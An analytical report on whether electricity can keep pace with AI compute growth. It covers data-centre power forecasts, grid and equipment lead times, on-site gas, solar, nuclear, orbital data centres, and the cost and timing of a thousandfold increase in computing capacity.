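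The figures from Smith and colleagues and from the IEA are hard to reconcile. If both were right, the United States would use about 65% of the electricity consumed by the world's data centres in 2030. In 2025 the IEA expected US data centres to use about 430 TWh in 2030, a third less than Smith and colleagues now expect. One reason for the gap is that Smith and colleagues start from forecasts of equipment sales and don't model shortages of grid power, while the IEA expects shortages to slow construction. Smith and colleagues also assign all of the world's custom AI chips, such as Google's TPUs, to the United States because they lack data on where the chips go. Their estimates for US data centres in 2030 range from 521 to 843 TWh, or 9.5 to 15.3% of the country's electricity use.

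The IEA's forecast may be too cautious about AI. *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that the agency expects 120 GW of new data-centre capacity by the end of the decade, more than three-quarters of it for AI servers. That is about 20 GW a year for AI, slightly less than the chips sold in 2026 need. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the IEA's satellite tracking also found 93 large "AI factories" under construction, with a planned capacity of around 50 GW. Those sites alone would double the capacity in place at the end of 2026.

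### Could the United States reach 500 GW by 2035?

Horton (2026), in *AI is going to run out of power*, extends the Epoch AI and EPRI forecast by five years. If US AI data centres grow from 5 GW in 2025 to 50 GW in 2030, they would reach 500 GW in 2035 at the same pace. Horton, who worked on energy policy for the British government, points out that they would then use more electricity than all American customers now buy.

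The comparison holds only if the data centres run at full power all year. At a constant 500 GW, they would use 4,380 TWh a year. Smith and colleagues put US data centres' consumption in 2024 at 192 TWh, or 4.7% of the national total, which implies a total of about 4,100 TWh.

| Average use of the 500 GW | Electricity per year | Share of US use in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4,380 TWh | 107% |
| 80% | 3,500 TWh | 86% |
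| 50% | 2,190 TWh | 54% |

Even at 50%, the country would have to raise its electricity supply by half for AI alone. Power plants and lines must also be able to meet peak demand, not just average demand. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, expects summer peak demand from all causes to rise by 224 GW in ten years, according to *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026). That is less than half of 500 GW, although the increase NERC forecast was 69% higher than the one it had forecast a year earlier.

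The pace of construction is a harder test. Tenfold growth every five years is 58% a year, so the United States would have to add over 180 GW of data centres in 2035 alone. The country added just over 200 GW of power plants in total between 2000 and 2005, during its last building boom.

The extrapolation also depends heavily on its starting point. World capacity at the end of 2025 was about 25 GW, which puts the US half at about 12 GW, not the 5 GW assumed. Growing from 12 to 50 GW by 2030 requires 33% a year, and five more years at that rate lead to about 210 GW. The 50 GW figure for 2030 is now too low as well, and extrapolating from such an uncertain baseline can establish little.

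Comparisons of growth rates can also mislead. *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) reports a calculation by the insurance broker Howden that power supplied to US data centres has grown 19% a year since 2000, while grid capacity has grown 2%. But data centres took only about 5% of grid capacity in 2025, so 19% growth from that base uses about another 1% of the grid's capacity a year, half of what the grid adds. If both rates continued, data centres would take 11% of capacity in 2030. Supplying them is still difficult because other users also want the new capacity and data centres cluster in a few places.

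### How long new supply takes

A developer can build a data centre in two or three years, or in under one if everything is ready, but the electrical equipment it needs usually takes longer.

| What the developer waits for | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| A new power plant, from grid request to operation (US) | 5 years |
| A large gas turbine | 5 years or more |
| A transformer | 2–3 years, or 5 and more for high-voltage units |
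| A high-voltage line or substation | 4–6 years |

**Grid connection.** The five-year figure for power plants is the median for US projects that began operating in 2025, according to Berkeley Lab research that Osmonbekov cites. It excludes projects that developers abandoned while waiting. Before a utility connects a large plant or customer, it has to study how the connection would affect the rest of the network, and it often has to reinforce lines. Utilities also have little recent practice at this, because US demand barely grew for about 25 years.

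The queue is a poor measure of future demand. Developers may apply in several places for one project, and the IEA notes that data centres often request larger connections than they initially need. Many projects also fall behind schedule. Horton cites a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that only a third of the 12 GW of large US campuses planned for that year was under construction.

Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, according to the IEA, and only a few companies make the large models. *The IEA Weighs in*, a summary of the agency's April report, gives a lead time of five years.

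**Transformers** raise the voltage of electricity for long-distance transmission and lower it for use in buildings. *The IEA Weighs in* gives a lead time of two to three years, while Horton reports five or more for high-voltage units. The difference probably comes from the type of transformer. Manufacturers design the largest ones for a particular site, and data centres of a gigawatt or more need that kind.

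A new power line crosses land with many owners and often several jurisdictions, each of which may have to approve it. O'Sullivan reports that lines and substations take roughly twice as long as a data centre. Bain estimates that new generation and transmission take four years or longer, which it attributes partly to regulation.

These waits can overlap. A developer can order a transformer while the utility studies the connection, so the total delay is close to the longest single wait rather than the sum. With a wait of five years, most large equipment that will operate in 2030 is already on order. Supply in 2035 still depends on the orders companies will place and the factories they will build before about 2030.

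### On-site gas

A company that generates its own electricity doesn't have to wait for a grid connection. The Colossus site in Memphis, which its owner says it built in 122 days, has run on dozens of portable gas turbines. Some US states now require large data centres to supply their own power.

Without the grid as a backup, a data centre operator needs spare generators for breakdowns, maintenance and sudden swings in demand. The power used by AI servers can rise or fall by more than half of the site's rated capacity within a second. The IEA calculates that a reliable supply from on-site gas requires 30 to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre needs, so a 1 GW site would need 1.3 to 1.7 GW of generators.

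Those generators come from the same manufacturers, which already have long waiting lists. Small turbines and engines are quicker to get than large ones, but Horton reports that waits for portable turbines are growing too. According to *The IEA Weighs in*, developers have proposed 70 GW of on-site power, but only 5.6 GW is under construction. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas by 2030. After setting aside the spare capacity it considers necessary, that could supply 9 to 21 GW of data centres.

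This falls short of replacing the grid. Howden estimates that data centres would have to find about 110 GW elsewhere to keep their share of US grid capacity at 5% through 2030, and it thinks they are unlikely to do so.

### Solar panels and batteries

Factories can make solar panels and batteries in large numbers at short notice. *Offgrid AI*, a white paper that Horton discusses, argues that private networks of panels and batteries could let AI data centres grow quickly.

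Running a site that draws a constant gigawatt on solar power would take at least 4 GW of panels, because panels in a sunny region produce about a quarter of their rated output on average. At two hectares per megawatt, they would cover 80 square kilometres. The site would also need 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries to get through 16 hours with little sun, and gas generators or still more panels for cloudy weeks.

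Horton accepts that this could work for a 100-megawatt data centre but not for one of a gigawatt or more. A private network that large also needs high-voltage transformers and other made-to-order parts, so it would face the same wait as the grid.

Developers could avoid much of this problem by building ten sites of 100 megawatts instead of a single large one. Running models doesn't require all the chips to be in one place, and Smith and colleagues expect it to take about 80% of AI servers' power in 2030. Small sites would be less suitable for the largest training runs, which need fast links between chips. Building small sites would also require more land and permits, and each site would need its own staff and spare equipment. Solar power could therefore supply a substantial part of the additional electricity AI needs in sunny countries, but the largest campuses would be hard to power this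 way because transformers are scarce.

### Flexible demand

Grids have spare capacity for most of the year, because their owners build them for the hours of highest demand. A data centre that agrees to cut its electricity use in those hours can often connect before the utility has reinforced the grid. Rob Gramlich of the consultancy Grid Strategies told Osmonbekov that many data centres will have to accept such interruptible connections or wait years for full service.

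A data centre that shuts down for 1% of the year loses about 88 hours of computing, compared with 8,760 hours if it waits a year for a full connection. Operators can lose even less by moving work to another region, running chips more slowly or drawing on batteries. The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030, partly to smooth rapid swings in their own power demand.

IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* (2026) estimates that over 2,500 GW of projects are stuck in connection queues worldwide, and that flexible connections and better use of existing lines could make room for up to 1,600 GW. Only part of the 1,600 GW would go to data centres, because the queues also include wind farms, solar farms, batteries and other large customers. These measures let a grid use its existing plants and lines for more hours, but plants still have to generate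 the energy.

Data centres can also make better use of their existing grid connections. If average consumption rose from 50% to 80% of a connection's capacity, the same wires would deliver 1.6 times as much electricity, though this gain can happen only once.

### Nuclear power

Technology companies have agreed to buy electricity from small modular reactors, which manufacturers would build largely in factories. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026) reports that conditional deals grew from 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW. The deals depend on the reactors working and getting approval, and few such reactors have operated commercially.

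If half of the 45 GW were running by 2035, nuclear power would supply about 20 GW, or 4% of the 500 GW estimated for AI. Before then, AI's nuclear power will come mostly from existing plants. When a data centre buys the output of a plant that already supplies the grid, other customers need electricity from elsewhere, so the deal adds nothing to the total supply unless it keeps the plant from closing.

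### Building abroad

Countries that are already expanding their grids quickly can add data centres with less strain. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecasts that electricity demand will grow by 5.5% in China in 2026 and by close to 2% in the United States. China uses roughly 10,000 TWh a year, so its demand would grow by about 550 TWh, which is more than all the world's data centres used in 2025 and about seven times the US increase.

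China could therefore power a very large AI industry. The IEA forecasts that coal will supply nearly half of the electricity for China's AI data centres in 2030. But access to advanced chips limits China more than electricity does. US export controls keep most of the best chips out, so Chinese electricity adds little to world AI compute unless the rules change or China's own chipmakers catch up.

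The Gulf states have plentiful gas and sun, as well as land and state funds, and can approve projects quickly. The United Arab Emirates announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi in 2025. Several projects of that size would still meet only a small share of the hundreds of gigawatts that AI may need by 2035, and they would also need turbines, transformers and US export licences. The IEA reports attacks on data centres in conflict zones and says it is unclear how the energy crisis linked to the conflict in the Middle East will affect where companies build.

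Companies that build data centres abroad can still face opposition. In February 2026, residents of Johor, a large data-centre hub in Malaysia, protested against the industry's water use, according to Eco-Business's *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*.

### Local opposition and moratoria

Arshad reports that US voters rejected data-centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on November 3, 2026. In a survey that summer by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, 61% of adults opposed new data centres in their area. New York State has placed a moratorium on new data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a federal moratorium on sites larger than 20 megawatts. Twenty megawatts is enough for only about 8,000 Rubin chips, by Nvidia's figures for its own data-centre design,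 so the federal moratorium would cover almost every site built for frontier AI.

Electricity bills are a major reason for the opposition. Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimated that data centres raised wholesale power prices by nearly 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area in 2025 and by almost 17% around Dallas–Fort Worth. Across the four grids they studied, data centres paid $3.12 billion of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs tied to their growth. Household bills rise by a smaller percentage than wholesale prices, which make up only 30 to 50% of those bills.

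The IEA argues that data centres need not raise electricity prices. Where a grid has spare capacity, a large and steady customer spreads the fixed costs over more electricity. The effect on prices depends on who pays for new power plants and lines where supply is tight. Rules that charge these costs to data centres would remove one cause of opposition, and AI companies could afford them.

Local bans mainly delay projects and move them elsewhere. They would have little effect on the national total if a few large states stayed open, though developers would lose sites that already have good connections. A federal moratorium would be far more serious, because about half of the world's AI capacity is in the United States and other countries would need years to make up for the lost growth.

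### Can money buy faster supply?

People who think electricity won't hold AI back point out that it is a small part of the cost of computing. A 1 GW data centre costs around $50 billion. The electricity to run it at full power for five years would cost $3.5 billion at $80 per megawatt-hour, and tripling the price would add $7 billion. But if the equipment lasts five years, the site must bring in at least $10 billion a year to recover its cost, so its owner would do better to pay triple for electricity than to open a year late.

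AI companies can therefore outbid nearly everyone else. They can pay other buyers for their places in the queue for turbines, use inefficient small generators or build more spare capacity than a utility would. Chip sales have kept growing rapidly, which gives this view some support, and Dylan Patel sees chips rather than electricity as the main constraint. In an earlier analysis of power supply, Epoch AI concluded that training compute could keep growing 4-fold a year through 2030, with the largest run drawing over 5 GW.

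Horton answers that paying more can't speed up deliveries when there aren't enough factories to make the equipment. A buyer who pays for an earlier place in the queue just makes another buyer wait longer for a transformer. Total supply rises only when manufacturers expand, and they have reason to be careful. In the early 2000s they expanded to supply a boom in US power plant construction, and then demand collapsed. By 2005 the Swiss-Swedish company ABB, one of the largest transformer makers, was closing plants and cutting 10% of the jobs in that business. *The IEA Weighs in* reports that manufacturers now plan modest expansion at existing factories and few new ones.

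AI companies could take on much of that risk by paying for factories in advance or guaranteeing orders for ten years. A transformer factory costs far less than a large data centre. Horton also thinks compute could keep growing smoothly into the 2030s if AI companies invested in energy infrastructure now. The disagreement is mostly about whether they will act early enough, and whether short-term purchases can make up the shortfall if they don't.

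The evidence favours Horton for the next few years. The on-site gas power that the IEA forecasts would supply at most about a fifth of US AI capacity in 2030, so most new data centres will still depend on the grid. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh expects 50 to 60% of US data-centre projects to miss the one- to two-year schedules developers hope for. By 2035, however, manufacturers will have had time to build factories and run them for several years, and the argument from cost becomes much stronger.

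### Capacity in 2030 and 2035

The simplest way to estimate future power capacity is to start from the amount the world adds in a year, about 25 GW in 2026, and ask how fast that amount can grow. Retired equipment doesn't need to be subtracted, because power connections outlast chips and a company can replace old chips with new ones on the same connection.

| Yearly growth in the capacity added | End of 2030 | End of 2035 | Growth from 2026 to 2035 |
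|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 GW | 275 GW | 5.5-fold |
| 15% | 195 GW | 530 GW | 11-fold |
| 25% | 230 GW | 860 GW | 17-fold |

The case without growth is close to the IEA's forecast for AI until 2030 and continues at the same pace afterwards. It would require equipment makers to stay cautious for a decade. In the middle case, total capacity grows 22% a year after 2030, the same rate Smith and colleagues project for US data centres' grid connections from 2024 to 2030. The fastest case probably requires AI companies to finance new turbine and transformer factories soon.

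In the middle case, AI data centres would use 2,300 to 3,700 TWh in 2036 if they ran at 50 to 80% of capacity. That is 7 to 12% of the world's expected electricity use in 2030. The sites added in 2035 would increase demand by roughly 400 to 600 TWh, about as much as China's total demand now grows in a year. China is therefore a precedent for a build-out on that scale, but it has an unusually large construction industry for power plants and lines.

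If the United States kept half of the total capacity in the middle case, it would have about 265 GW. At 50% use, AI there would consume about 28% as much electricity as the whole country did in 2024. To reach 500 GW, the United States would need nearly all the capacity in the middle case, or close to 60% of it in the fastest case.

By 2030, factories could be making chips faster than these additions can power them. The earlier estimate of chip production implies that systems built with that year's chips alone would draw about 92 GW. In the middle case, the world would add 44 GW of data-centre capacity in 2030, and retiring the chips sold in 2025 would free roughly another 16 GW. Even the fastest case would leave some chips without power. Because the estimate of chip production is uncertain, a shortage of electricity by then is likely but not certain.

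Companies would respond partly by replacing old chips sooner. For example, swapping H100s for Rubin chips would roughly triple the computing a site can do on its existing grid connection.

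## How much energy could be available in the long run

The estimate of 500 GW for 2035 depends on how fast people can build power plants, lines and transformers. Over several decades, sunlight, land and waste heat matter more. Davidson and colleagues, who also estimated the physical limit of chip efficiency, calculated that AI's energy supply on Earth could grow about 300,000-fold, but this would require solar panels over more than half the planet. Solar farms on a few percent of the world's land could still increase that supply several hundredfold. If chips keep improving, a thousandfold increase in computing power would need far less energy than that.

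### Forethought's calculation with AI's share in 2026

The calculation, from February 2025, has four steps:

1. Data centres used 1 to 1.5% of the world's electricity, and AI accounted for 10 to 20% of that, or 0.1 to 0.3% of the world total.
2. AI's share could rise about 100-fold, to between 10 and 30%.
3. Solar power on Earth could raise the world's energy supply about 3,000-fold.
4. Multiplying 100 by 3,000 gives 300,000, or roughly five orders of magnitude.

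AI's share has grown a lot since then. The world uses roughly 30,000 TWh of electricity a year, an average of 3.4 terawatts (TW, or thousands of gigawatts). If the 50 GW of AI data centres in place at the end of 2026 run at 50 to 80% of capacity, they use 220 to 350 TWh a year, or about 1% of the total. One percent is an average of 34 GW. The share can now rise only 10- to 30-fold before it reaches the same 10 to 30%. The total room for growth falls to 30,000- to 90,000-fold, although the limit hasn't changed.

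The factor of 3,000 is plausible only for electricity. Three thousand times today's electricity supply is about 10,000 TW, Sharma's figure for a civilisation that harnesses the sunlight striking its planet. Humanity's total energy use, which includes fuel for transport, heating and industry, averages 20 TW, so 10,000 TW is only 500 times as much.

Even for electricity, 3,000-fold growth, to about 10,000 TW, is extreme. About 90,000 TW of sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. Solar panels that convert a fifth of it would have to cover more than half of that surface, oceans included, to produce 10,000 TW. If they covered only the land, all of it, they would produce about 5,000 TW.

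### Land and panels for 1 and 10 terawatts

Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) assumes that solar power at a sunny site without gas backup requires 4.6 kilowatts of panels and 80 kilowatt-hours of batteries per kilowatt of constant supply. The table combines these figures with the earlier figure of two hectares per megawatt of panels. It also assumes that the world installs 600 GW of solar a year, roughly the 2024 level.

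| | 1 TW of constant power | 10 TW of constant power |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 4.6 TW | 46 TW |
| Land | 93,000 km² | 930,000 km² |
| Share of the world's land | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| Solar installations at the 2024 rate | 8 years | 77 years |
| Batteries | 80 TWh | 800 TWh |

The land needed for 1 TW is about the size of Portugal, and for 10 TW it is a little smaller than Egypt. Batteries are a bigger problem than panels. Factories made roughly 1.5 TWh of batteries in 2024, so making 80 TWh would take about 50 years at that rate. Forethought's cheaper design uses gas turbines in bad weather and needs only 12 hours of battery storage, or 12 TWh per terawatt. But it needs enough turbines to carry the full load, and turbines are already scarce.

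### When waste heat would warm the climate

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses ends up as heat. The warming caused by carbon dioxide gives a sense of how much heat would matter. Doubling the amount of carbon dioxide in the air traps about 4 extra watts per square metre of the Earth's surface and eventually warms the planet by about 3°C, or 0.75°C for each watt per square metre. The Earth's surface is 510 trillion square metres, so one watt per square metre amounts to 510 trillion watts.

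| Extra heat | Per square metre | Eventual warming |
|---|---|---|
| 10 TW | 0.02 W | 0.015°C |
| 70 TW | 0.14 W | 0.1°C |
| 1,000 TW | 2 W | 1.5°C |
| 10,000 TW | 20 W | 15°C |

If 0.1°C of warming counts as noticeable, the threshold is about 70 TW of extra heat, or 2,000 times AI's average power in 2026. The amount of electricity that produces this much heat depends on the power source. Nuclear plants turn only about a third of their heat into electricity, so they would reach the threshold at 23 TW of electricity. Solar panels mostly absorb sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway, but they are darker than desert sand. If sand reflects 35% of sunlight and panels reflect 10%, panels generating 1 TW of electricity absorb about 1.6 TW more than the sand did, so desert solar power would reach the threshold at about 45 TW.

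Land becomes a serious constraint at a similar scale. Solar farms on 5% of the world's land would supply about 80 TW. If AI used 30% of that, it would have 24 TW, or 700 times its average power use in 2026. This is a more realistic long-run limit than the 1,000 to 3,000 TW that Davidson and colleagues propose for AI alone.

### The case for computing in orbit

A satellite can circle the Earth above the line between day and night, where its solar panels are almost always in sunlight. Forethought estimates that a panel there produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on Earth. The satellite needs hardly any batteries and no grid connection, and it radiates its waste heat into space.

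In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) describe Google's plan for clusters of such satellites, linked by lasers. They think low orbits with near-constant sunlight have room for terawatts of computing. Solar farms on Earth could supply at least that much power, but space has far more room in the very long run. Davidson and colleagues add another factor of a billion for capturing all the Sun's light, which would require surrounding the Sun with collectors.

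Moving computing to orbit would not relieve a shortage of chips, and it would save little money even if launches became cheap. Forethought estimates that a gigawatt of computing costs $37.6 billion over five years in a data centre on the grid, of which $25.6 billion is for chips and other computing hardware. In orbit, the total would be $48.2 billion if launches cost $250 per kilogram, $35.0 billion at $100 and $30.3 billion at $50. The saving at $100 is 7%, and avoiding the wait for a grid connection could be worth more than that.

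### The break-even launch price

Forethought puts the present cost of reaching orbit at about $1,500 per kilogram. Published break-even prices for orbital data centers range from $50 to $1,000 per kilogram, largely because they compare different things. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) starts from the cost of power supply, cooling and buildings on Earth, $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt of computing equipment. A satellite weighs 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, building and launching it can together cost at most $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to break even, before counting communications and operations.

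| Study | Comparison | Break-even price per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Power supply alone, against off-grid solar on Earth | $250 for launch |
| Forethought | Power supply alone, against the cheapest source on Earth | $50 for launch |
| Forethought | Whole data centre | $100 for launch |
| Agüera y Arcas and colleagues | Launch, against electricity costs in US data centres | $200 for launch |
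| Turyshev | Power, cooling and buildings | $250–1,000 for launch and construction |

For a whole data centre, the most relevant launch price is $100 per kilogram. Reaching it depends on Starship, which SpaceX designed to be fully reusable. Forethought estimates that launches would cost about $475 per kilogram if SpaceX throws each Starship away, $228 if it uses each booster ten times but discards the upper stage, and $93 if it uses both stages ten times. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues instead extrapolate from SpaceX's past prices, which fell about 20% with each doubling of the total mass launched. If that trend continues, roughly 180 Starship launches a year would bring prices below $200 per kilogram by about 2035.

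The weight of the satellites is just as important, because it determines how many launches are needed. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, assumes 10 kilograms per kilowatt. Forethought calculates that the solar panels alone would weigh 17.6 kilograms per kilowatt of constant power if they were like those on SpaceX's Starlink satellites. If Starship carries 150 tonnes per launch, a gigawatt would take about 67 launches at Musk's 10 kilograms per kilowatt and 267 at 40 kilograms.

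### Heat, repair and radiation

Cooling is less of an obstacle than it first appears, because the radiators would be smaller than the solar panels. A satellite can lose heat only by radiating it, and the amount radiated rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature. Forethought calculates that a two-sided panel sheds 633 watts per square metre at 20°C and 866 at 40°C, after subtracting the heat it absorbs from the Sun and the Earth. At those rates, a gigawatt would need 1.2 to 1.6 square kilometres of radiators. Turyshev's more cautious figure is 2.5 square kilometres, compared with an estimated 5.6 for the solar panels.

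The difficulty is making radiators light enough. Those on the International Space Station shed about 13 watts of heat per kilogram, while Forethought assumes 175 to 360. Nobody has flown such light radiators at the necessary scale. If designers had to use radiators like the station's and launches cost $250 per kilogram, a gigawatt would cost over $8 billion more.

Repair may be the harder problem. About 9% of the chips in a large Meta cluster failed per year, and technicians could replace them. In orbit they would stay broken, so at that rate 38% would be lost after five years. Forethought therefore adds 38% to the cost of everything except the chips. This looks cautious, because the average loss over the five years would be about 20%. Turyshev calculates that losing 10% of satellites each year would raise the cost of the computing delivered by 27%. Each new generation of chips in orbit would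 also need new solar panels and radiators, whereas an owner on Earth can put new chips into an old building.

**Radiation** looks manageable in low orbits. Google fired protons at one of its TPUs and estimated that a shielded chip would receive 750 rad, a unit of radiation dose, in five years. The chip's memory first showed irregularities at 2,000 rad, and the chip had no permanent failures up to 15,000. Radiation also caused undetected errors, at a rate equivalent to about nine a year in orbit. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider that probably acceptable for running models but say its effect on training needs more study. Forethought warns that the dose is far higher at 800 to 1,000 kilometres, where chips could start to degrade within one or two years.

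The connections between satellites would also limit training in orbit. Van Berkel compares 8,000 satellites in a three-dimensional grid with 8,000 racks of chips on Earth. Only about 400 links would connect the two halves of the grid, compared with at least 4,000 on Earth, so data would move much more slowly between distant chips. Van Berkel concludes that orbit might suit running models but is unlikely to be competitive for training the largest ones.

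Replacing satellites every five years would also pollute the upper atmosphere. In a simulation that van Berkel cites, 10,000 tonnes of satellites burning up each year changed temperatures there by about 1.5°C. If Musk met his goal of launching a million tonnes a year, about a hundred times that mass would eventually burn up each year.

### Company projects in 2026

On November 25, 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission licensed SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites under the name Starmind. SpaceX must launch the first by November 2033, according to *Starmind* (Canales, 2026). It must launch all of them by 2040, according to Inquisitr's *FCC authorizes SpaceX to deploy up to 1 million AI satellites* (2026). If each satellite supplied 100 kilowatts, as van Berkel assumes, a million would supply 100 GW, a fifth of the capacity expected on Earth in 2035.

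SpaceX's stated goal is to add 100 GW a year, which it says will take thousands of launches annually. Canales counts about 145 Starship launches a year that regulators have approved or cleared, enough for roughly 0.5 GW by Forethought's estimate. Starship has reached orbit only twice, and Canales expects a pilot fleet at most. Canales used to work for Viasat, which opposed the licence, but the shortfall in approved launches is hard to dispute.

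The AI hardware in orbit so far is experimental. *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google launched a satellite with four TPUs on October 1 and plans a year of tests. The US startup Starcloud launched a single H100 in 2025, and a Chinese project has run one of Alibaba's language models on its satellites. *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) reports that Nvidia has announced a computer for Starmind.

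Forecasts for orbital computing differ widely. Musk predicted early in 2026 that SpaceX would be launching a few hundred gigawatts a year within five years. *To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026) projects that costs in orbit will match those on Earth in the late 2030s. The consultancy BCG thinks orbital data centres could be technically feasible at scale in five to ten years but are unlikely to compete on cost. Forethought expects little before 2030 but finds it credible that much of the computing capacity built in the 2030s could be in space. Its slow scenario has about 4 GW launched in 2031, while its fast one has up to 100 GW in orbit by the end of 2030. The fast scenario assumes SpaceX can rapidly reuse Starship by 2027, which now looks optimistic.

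### What a thousandfold increase needs

At today's average chip efficiency, a thousandfold increase in computing power would take an average of 34 TW, ten times the world's present electricity supply. If chips become 20 times as efficient, as expected by the mid-2030s, it would take 1.7 TW, or half the present supply. Ordinary power plants on Earth could provide that, though building them would be a huge job. China's electricity demand, growing at its current pace, would take 27 years to rise by that much.

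Solar installations alone could supply 1.7 TW within 20 years, but only if they keep growing. The table assumes that AI gets a quarter of all new panels, starting from 600 GW a year.

| Growth in yearly solar installations | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 TW | 0.6 TW |
| 20% a year | 1 TW | 7 TW |

In the faster case, AI would have panels for 1.7 TW after about 13 years. Growth of 20% a year would be slower than the roughly 30% a year in the decade to 2024, but batteries and grid equipment would have to keep up. Gas, nuclear and wind power could make up part of any shortfall.

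A thousandfold increase could therefore happen entirely on Earth. Space would matter more if chips stopped improving, because AI would then need tens of terawatts, enough to make land use and waste heat serious problems on Earth.

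## What a thousandfold increase would cost and how long it would take

The world could have about 140 times as much AI computing capacity at the end of 2035 as at the end of 2026. The increase would probably reach a thousandfold around 2044, with a range from 2039 to the mid-2050s. These dates come from combining the estimates of chip efficiency, chip production and power supply, then checking whether the required investment is affordable. AI investment would have to rise from about $1 trillion a year now to $5 trillion in 2035 and $8.5 trillion in 2044.

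### Three routes to a thousand

Computing capacity is power multiplied by efficiency, so it grows a thousandfold if the gains in power and efficiency multiply to 1,000. The table starts from the 50 GW of AI data centres in place at the end of 2026 and their chips' average efficiency of 4 × 10¹² FLOP/J. It uses a cost of $40 billion per gigawatt, of which $27 billion is for computing equipment that lasts five years.

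| | 10 times the efficiency, 100 times the power | 32 times each | 100 times the efficiency, 10 times the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency compared with Nvidia's Rubin | 4–5 times | 13–17 times | 41–53 times |
| Data-centre power | 5 TW | 1.6 TW | 500 GW |
| Share of the world's present electricity, at 50–80% use | 74–118% | 24–38% | 7–12% |
| Cost to build | $200 trillion | $64 trillion | $20 trillion |
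| Cost of replacing equipment, per year | $27 trillion | $8.6 trillion | $2.7 trillion |

The power figures are proportional to the starting point, so beginning with 30 GW would give 3 TW, about 1 TW and 300 GW.

If efficiency keeps growing by 30 to 40% a year, new chips will be efficient enough for the 5 TW route in four to six years. But 5 TW is ten times the power that AI could plausibly have by 2035, and building it would cost more than the world's annual output of roughly $120 trillion. The 500 GW route needs no more power than AI could plausibly have by 2035, but its chips would have to reach a third of the central physical limit for conventional chips. That is well beyond the industry's roadmap and would take 11 to 15 years at recent rates. The middle route needs somewhat less power than the 5 TW route and somewhat less efficient chips than the 500 GW route.

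All three routes need the same computing capacity, 50 billion H100-equivalents. Factories might make 5 billion a year by 2035. If they stayed at that level and chips lasted five years, the stock would stop growing at 25 billion, or 500 times its present size, so output would have to double again. More energy-efficient chips reduce the number of wafers needed only if they also do more computing per wafer, and chips that save energy by running at a lower voltage do less.

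### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which is the power used by the servers and network equipment. That equipment accounts for $26 billion, and the building, land and electrical works for the other $12 billion. The cost is about $30 billion per gigawatt of the site's total power, which also includes cooling and other overheads.

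Analysts at the brokerage Bernstein give higher figures. In June 2026 they estimated $47 billion per gigawatt for a site with Rubin chips and $40.5 billion for one with older Blackwell chips, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site. By October they had lowered the Rubin figure to $39.5 billion and estimated $34.6 billion for a site with OpenAI's own chip, according to 金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026). They lowered the Rubin figure mainly because they changed their assumptions about memory, which made up about a third of the cost of a Rubin rack in June. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information.

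At $40 billion per gigawatt, the 25 GW added in 2026 would cost $1 trillion. That is consistent with total AI investment, which Epoch AI expected to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026.

Using the same price for future gigawatts assumes that better chips won't cost more per watt. Epoch AI finds that the cost of AI chips per watt has stayed almost flat, so FLOP/s per dollar has risen about as fast as FLOP/J. But by 2035, chips may do ten times as much computing per joule as Rubin and only five times as much per wafer, so a gigawatt of them would use twice as much silicon as a gigawatt of Rubin chips. This need not raise the price much, because the processor silicon in a Rubin GPU costs only about $1,000 (at 19 GPUs per $20,000 wafer), while Bernstein puts the GPU's price at $55,000. Most of the difference is design, packaging and testing costs, plus Nvidia's profit.

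### How fast computing gets cheaper

The trend in FLOP/s per dollar gives a second way to estimate the cost of the three routes. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* covers 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and finds that FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.5 years, or grew 32% a year. For the GPUs that machine-learning researchers typically used, it doubled every 2.07 years.

The 49% annual gain since 2023 is faster, but it is based on only 12 quarters of sales and was uneven. According to Epoch AI, FLOP/s per dollar grew by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell. A longer comparison supports the higher rate. Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, costs 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but is about 200 times as fast, a 37-fold gain per dollar, or 49% a year. Both figures cover only the chips, and there is no reason to expect buildings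 and substations to get cheaper nearly as fast.

Bernstein's gigawatt of Rubin chips has 3,557 racks of 72 GPUs each. Nvidia's own design has more racks per gigawatt because Bernstein assumes that the racks run at full power. Bernstein's GPUs are equivalent to 2.3 million H100s, at about $17,500 per H100-equivalent, including a share of the building's cost. Fifty billion H100-equivalents would cost $875 trillion at that price. To reach the costs in the table, the price of computing must fall by the factors below.

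| Cost to build | Fall in price needed | Years at 49% a year | Years at 32% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 trillion | 4.4-fold | 4 | 5 |
| $64 trillion | 14-fold | 7 | 9 |
| $20 trillion | 44-fold | 9 | 14 |

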